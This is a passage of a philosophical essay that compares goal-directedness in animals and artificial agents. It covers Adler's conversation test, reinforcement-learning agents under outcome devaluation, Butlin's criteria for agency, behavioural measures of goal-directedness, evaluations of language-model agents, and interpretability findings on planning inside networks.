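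People who believe the difference is one of degree can protect their view just as easily. They can blame the test when an animal fails it, and when an animal partly succeeds, they can call its behaviour a rudimentary form of the human ability.

### What experiments can decide

The claim that animals entirely lack a trait is the easiest to test. One clear success refutes it, and each failure makes it more likely to be true. But a failure is little evidence if the animals don't understand the task or don't care about the reward. Apes and ravens keep tools for later, which refutes the claim that animals cannot prepare for a place they are not in. Experiments on imperceptible causes have not produced an equally clear success.

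To show that a difference in kind is superficial, researchers have to find the difference of degree beneath it. They could test the same children every month, measuring their memory and how many steps ahead they plan. If children began to make longer plans soon after their memory reached a certain span, and training their memory had the same effect, a memory threshold would be a good explanation. If no measured ability predicted the change, the difference would not be proven radical, because the researchers might have measured the wrong ability.

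Experiments can also test whether an animal considers its reasons. The handout *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* distinguishes acting on intentional states from acting on a reflective assessment of one's reasons, and quotes Boyle, who describes a rational subject as one who understands why she acts as she does. The chimpanzees that gave up a belief when its support failed may have made something like this reflective assessment. If further experiments confirmed that they had, Boyle would have to count them as rational or explain what they still lacked.

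It is much harder to test whether reason changes perception itself. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007) found that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the colours had different names, and that doing a verbal task at the same time removed this advantage. English speakers showed no such advantage. Boyle could say that language had changed how Russian speakers see blue. An additive theorist could say that they see it as everyone does, and the words help them judge what they see. Both can accept every measurement, so their dispute is at least partly about what should count as the same ability.

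## What counts as goal-directed in an artificial agent

Engineers know what they put into a machine, whereas nobody can find out how a chimpanzee planned by taking it apart. Adler's conversation test for machines depends on this advantage. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, a reprinted chapter of his 1967 book, Adler (2004) ruled out computers that merely carry out a program. The machine had to learn from experience, including how to use a language such as English, starting with little more built in than a baby has. It did not have to work like a brain, just as an aeroplane does not have to fly like a bird.

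We credit people with conceptual thought because they speak in sentences, so Adler thought we would have to do the same for a machine that passed a test of conversation. Someone could still say that an immaterial factor had entered the machine unnoticed, but Adler did not take that seriously. His own argument for an immaterial intellect would be "falsified by observable facts", and he would have to look for the mistake in it. In *Intellect*, he called it "highly improbable" that anyone would build such a machine.

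In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested three systems besides GPT-4.5, which questioners usually took for the human. LLaMa-3.1, another language model given the same instructions, passed for human 56% of the time. This was not significantly different from guessing, the result Adler had asked for. But ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's remarks back into questions, passed 23% of the time. The test is lenient if such a simple program can fool questioners nearly a quarter of the time.

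Passing the test would not show that a machine has goals. Adler expected such machines to lack consciousness, pleasure, pain and anger, and said this did not affect the test's outcome. Rats, by contrast, work for food they want, though they have never named anything. To find out whether a machine does anything for the sake of a result, we need tests like the ones psychologists devised for rats.

### A lever that stops being worth pressing

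In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Model-free systems store one value for each action in each situation and choose the action with the highest value. Model-based systems learn a model of what each action leads to and use it to predict the results of their options before choosing.

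Suppose a model-free agent and a model-based agent each have a lever. Pressing it produces a pellet worth 1, while resting is worth 0.1. After long training, the model-free agent has stored a value of 1 for pressing and 0.1 for resting. The model-based agent has separately stored that pressing produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1.

We now tell both agents that a pellet is worth 0. For the model-based agent, we change one number in a table. It works out that pressing will bring 0 and resting 0.1, and it stops at once. The model-free agent has no number for the pellet that we could change, only the 1 it stored for pressing. It carries on until experience has lowered that number, by a rule much like the one in Lind's model of the ravens:

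new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If the learning rate α is 0.5, the value of pressing falls to 0.5 after one press, then to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 after the next three. The agent rests only after the fourth press, when the value is below 0.1.

Relearning takes longer if the pellet is a step further away. Suppose the lever opens a tray, and the agent then takes a pellet from the tray. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a standard method called Q-learning, which moves the value of an action by a fraction of

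R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1. The first press after the change does not alter the value of pressing, because the agent still values taking the pellet at 1 when the tray opens. Taking the pellet lowers that value, and the next press then lowers the value of pressing by a fraction of that loss.

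| Presses since the pellet lost its value | Value of pressing if the lever drops a pellet | Value of pressing if the lever opens a tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.06 (stops) | 0.31 |
| 5 | | 0.19 |
| 6 | | 0.11 |
| 7 | | 0.06 (stops) |

The model-free agent behaves like a rat with a habit, and the model-based agent behaves like a rat that passes the devaluation test. If tested without pellets, as the rats are, the model-free agent would also slow down, but no faster than an identical agent whose pellets had kept their value.

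A contingency degradation test gives a different result. Suppose the pellet keeps its value of 1 but now arrives whether the agent presses or rests. Resting is then worth 1.1. If the model-free agent occasionally tries resting, its stored value for resting rises from 0.1 to about 1.04 after four rests, just above the value of pressing. The agent then stops pressing, although it has never stored anything about pellets. So when a rat gives up an action that no longer makes a difference, this is weaker evidence that the rat represents the action's result than it first appears, unless the rat also passes a devaluation test.

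### Which learners have goals

Under the psychologists' criteria, only the model-based agent would have a goal. Butlin thinks both types of learner can have one. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something in its surroundings. A bird meets this condition when it learns to peck at red pellets.

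Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets this criterion. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. One pattern of activity in the network may indicate a panda, and the network has learned to respond to that pattern with the label "panda". But AlexNet does not pursue anything. The label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it could never learn to give a label for the sake of what follows.

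Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is what an output contributes to later reward. The agent with the tray qualifies whether it is model-free and learns by crediting the lever press for the later pellet, or model-based and predicts that the press will lead to the pellet.

This has two odd consequences. The simpler agent, whose lever drops a pellet directly, would probably not count, because pressing leaves it in the same situation as before, even though the difference between the two agents is small. If an engineer recorded everything an agent did and used supervised learning to train a perfect copy, Butlin would deny that the copy was an agent, because its training only matched it to a record and took no account of where its outputs led. The distinction doesn't help predict what the two systems will do unless they start learning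 again. The original would then adjust to a change in the reward, while the copy would go on matching the record.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) proposes a second criterion, closer to the one psychologists use. He argues that a system that searches forward through a model of its environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of any agent, which would exclude model-free learners altogether.

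We know every number inside the lever agents, so no further experiment could settle which of them "really" has a goal. Butlin's looser criterion is useful for separating systems that pursue results from systems that only classify. The stricter criterion is better for comparisons with animals, because it is the one psychologists have applied to rats.

### Goals measured from outside

We can identify the lever agents' goals directly, but engineers can seldom do this with a large network, so some researchers define agents by how they would behave if circumstances changed. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently.

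A post about the work, also called *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese on ice. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the mouse slips to the opposite side from the one it heads for one time in five, so heading right gets it the cheese 80% of the time. If a researcher makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side four times in five, it should head left instead. A mouse that would switch is adapting to the effects of its actions. It would have no reason to adapt if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, so a researcher can infer that it was moving to get the cheese.

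The definition is close to contingency degradation, and closer still to Hershberger's alley, where chicks had to walk away from their food to reach it and mostly failed to learn. But whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how long it has to adapt. With enough time to relearn, the model-free lever agent qualifies as easily as the one that looks ahead. Over thousands of generations, even chicks might qualify, since those that walked away from food would presumably survive better if food always receded when approached. A researcher who uses the definition therefore has to state which kind of adaptation counts.

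MacDermott and colleagues give a number instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we suppose that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random. For a single choice, the score is

max over β of the average of: log₂ p(a) − log₂ (1/n)

Here n is the number of available actions, and p(a) is the probability we would give to the system's action a if we assumed it had the goal. We average over the actions the system actually takes. To get p(a), we imagine an agent that acts as randomly as it can while still achieving the goal to a given degree. It chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β × u(a), where u(a) is how well the action serves the goal. The number β measures how strictly the imagined agent pursues the goal, and we choose the β that best predicts the system's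 actions.

Suppose a system has two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and presses the better one 90% of the time. The best prediction is also 90%, which takes a β of about 2.2. The score is then

0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

A system that always pressed the better lever would score 1, and one that pressed both equally would score 0. For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues compute the imagined agent's choices from the values of later situations, and can also search for the goal when it is unknown.

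However, a model-free agent and a model-based agent both score 1 as long as the better lever stays better. The score measures how well a goal summarises what a system has done, and a habit that used to serve a goal fits that summary perfectly. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher would have to devalue the pellet and score each agent again before it had time to relearn.

### How language models pursue a task

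Developers can make a language model, which learns to predict text, into an agent by letting its outputs operate tools or make moves in a task. If the agent does badly, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to distinguish these explanations by measuring a model's skills on small subtasks and then setting it a larger task that combines them. If the model's separate skills would allow it to earn 80 points but it earns only 60, it has fallen a quarter short of what it could have earned, even if 60 is the highest score of any model.

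Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed in this sense. They interpret a shortfall as a model's unwillingness to use an ability it has. This assumes that combining skills is not a separate skill, which is doubtful. A cook who can chop, fry and time an egg may still burn the food when she has to do all three at once.

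*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varied the task instead. It reports that a language model agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally hard, but that irrelevant cues that looked like goals could sway it. Köhler's chimpanzee Koko similarly set off readily for a stick but had trouble getting past the fruit on the way. Both failures suggest that something in view can displace the goal an agent started with, although Koko was diverted by something he actually wanted.

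Language models can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

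A system can hardly finish a sixteen-hour task unless it returns to its target after each setback. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. McDougall's marks of purpose were much the same, and Hershberger's trolley met them. But the trolley is too simple to get through sixteen hours of varied obstacles, so finishing such a task is still some evidence of goal-directedness. It doesn't show whether the system would drop a target that had lost its value.

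### Plans inside a network

Researchers can look directly for plans inside a neural network, which they cannot yet do in comparable detail in an ape's brain. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game.

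Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could identify, from the network's internal activity, which squares it would cross and which way it would push the boxes. By altering that activity to represent a different route, the researchers could make the network take it. The network had evidently learned to plan, so the label "model-free" describes how it was trained but not everything it can do.

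This is good evidence that the network works out which moves lead to a result, but it does not show that the network would pass a devaluation test. Training fixed its goal, and there is no obvious way to tell it that boxes on marked squares are now worth nothing. By contrast, the rats in the devaluation experiments adjusted to a change in what they wanted, but their behaviour did not prove that they had worked out a plan.

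Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a small plan inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already contained patterns of activity representing "rabbit", the word that went on to end the line. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", the model wrote a different line ending in "green".

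The model represented a word that was still to come, and this representation affected which words came before it. That fits the definition of foresight, though the model looked ahead only to the end of a line. Butlin had already considered a similar case, arguing that a language model that learned to look ahead at possible later words would not thereby be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better. When a model learns from existing text, its predictions do not change the text it sees next.

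His argument applies to models that have learned only in this way. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, in which one output changes the next input and the reward may come only at the end. The resulting systems can have goals by Butlin's own standard. However, in the abstract of a later paper, listed on PhilPeople, he says that software that consults a language model to decide what to do is not obviously an agent.

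### Concepts without wants

Adler held that the mark of conceptual thought is thinking about things nobody can perceive, and language models use the words "justice" and "infinity" as readily as "apple". He challenged chimpanzees to handle "if" and "not" and to learn a word from its definition. Language models do the first, and Tom Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could generally use an invented word sensibly in a sentence after reading its definition.

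A critic could use Adler's rule of parsimony to challenge this evidence. The models learned from text in which people had often used "justice" sensibly, so they might write about it just by continuing familiar patterns. That explanation is plausible for a routine essay on justice, but less so for an original proof about infinite sets. Adler could not easily make this objection, because he had accepted conversation as a sufficient test and said that the machine could achieve it by different means.

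The same objection applies to plans, since a model that plans a rhyme or a week's work has learned from people who made such plans. But people also get most of their concepts and many of their plans from others, and, if Heyes is right, some of their ways of thinking too. Learning a plan from human text doesn't mean the model fails to use it. In the rhyming experiment, when the researchers changed the plan, the line changed with it.

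A better reason to hesitate before attributing wants to a language model is that it first learns sentences about wanting things and may never acquire the wants, whereas a child wants milk long before she can talk about it. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, suggests that complex desires have to be built out of simpler ones, and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, lack the simpler ones and so do not "really care".

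Outcome devaluation could test part of this, but language makes the result hard to interpret. If researchers tell a model that points no longer count and it stops collecting them, it may have lost a reason to collect them, or it may be following what it takes to be an instruction. Researchers could follow the rat experiment more closely by training a model to take one action for one result and a different action for another. They would then lower the value of one result through separate training in which neither action was available. If the model immediately took the action for that result less often, without any feedback, it would have met the desire criterion in the same way as the rats.

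Some philosophers think it matters morally whether an AI system is goal-directed. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both, and so may have interests that count. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes agency its first condition for being a person. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, says that the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably enough for moral standing and may be necessary for it. If it is necessary, a machine could pass every test of goal-directed behaviour given to rats and still lack moral standing.

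Adler noted that philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars would regard a robot as a person if it could converse. He disagreed because he thought a person must also have free will, which nothing wholly material could have. A conversing machine would have shown that human thought needs nothing immaterial, and by his reasoning humans would then not be persons in the full sense either.
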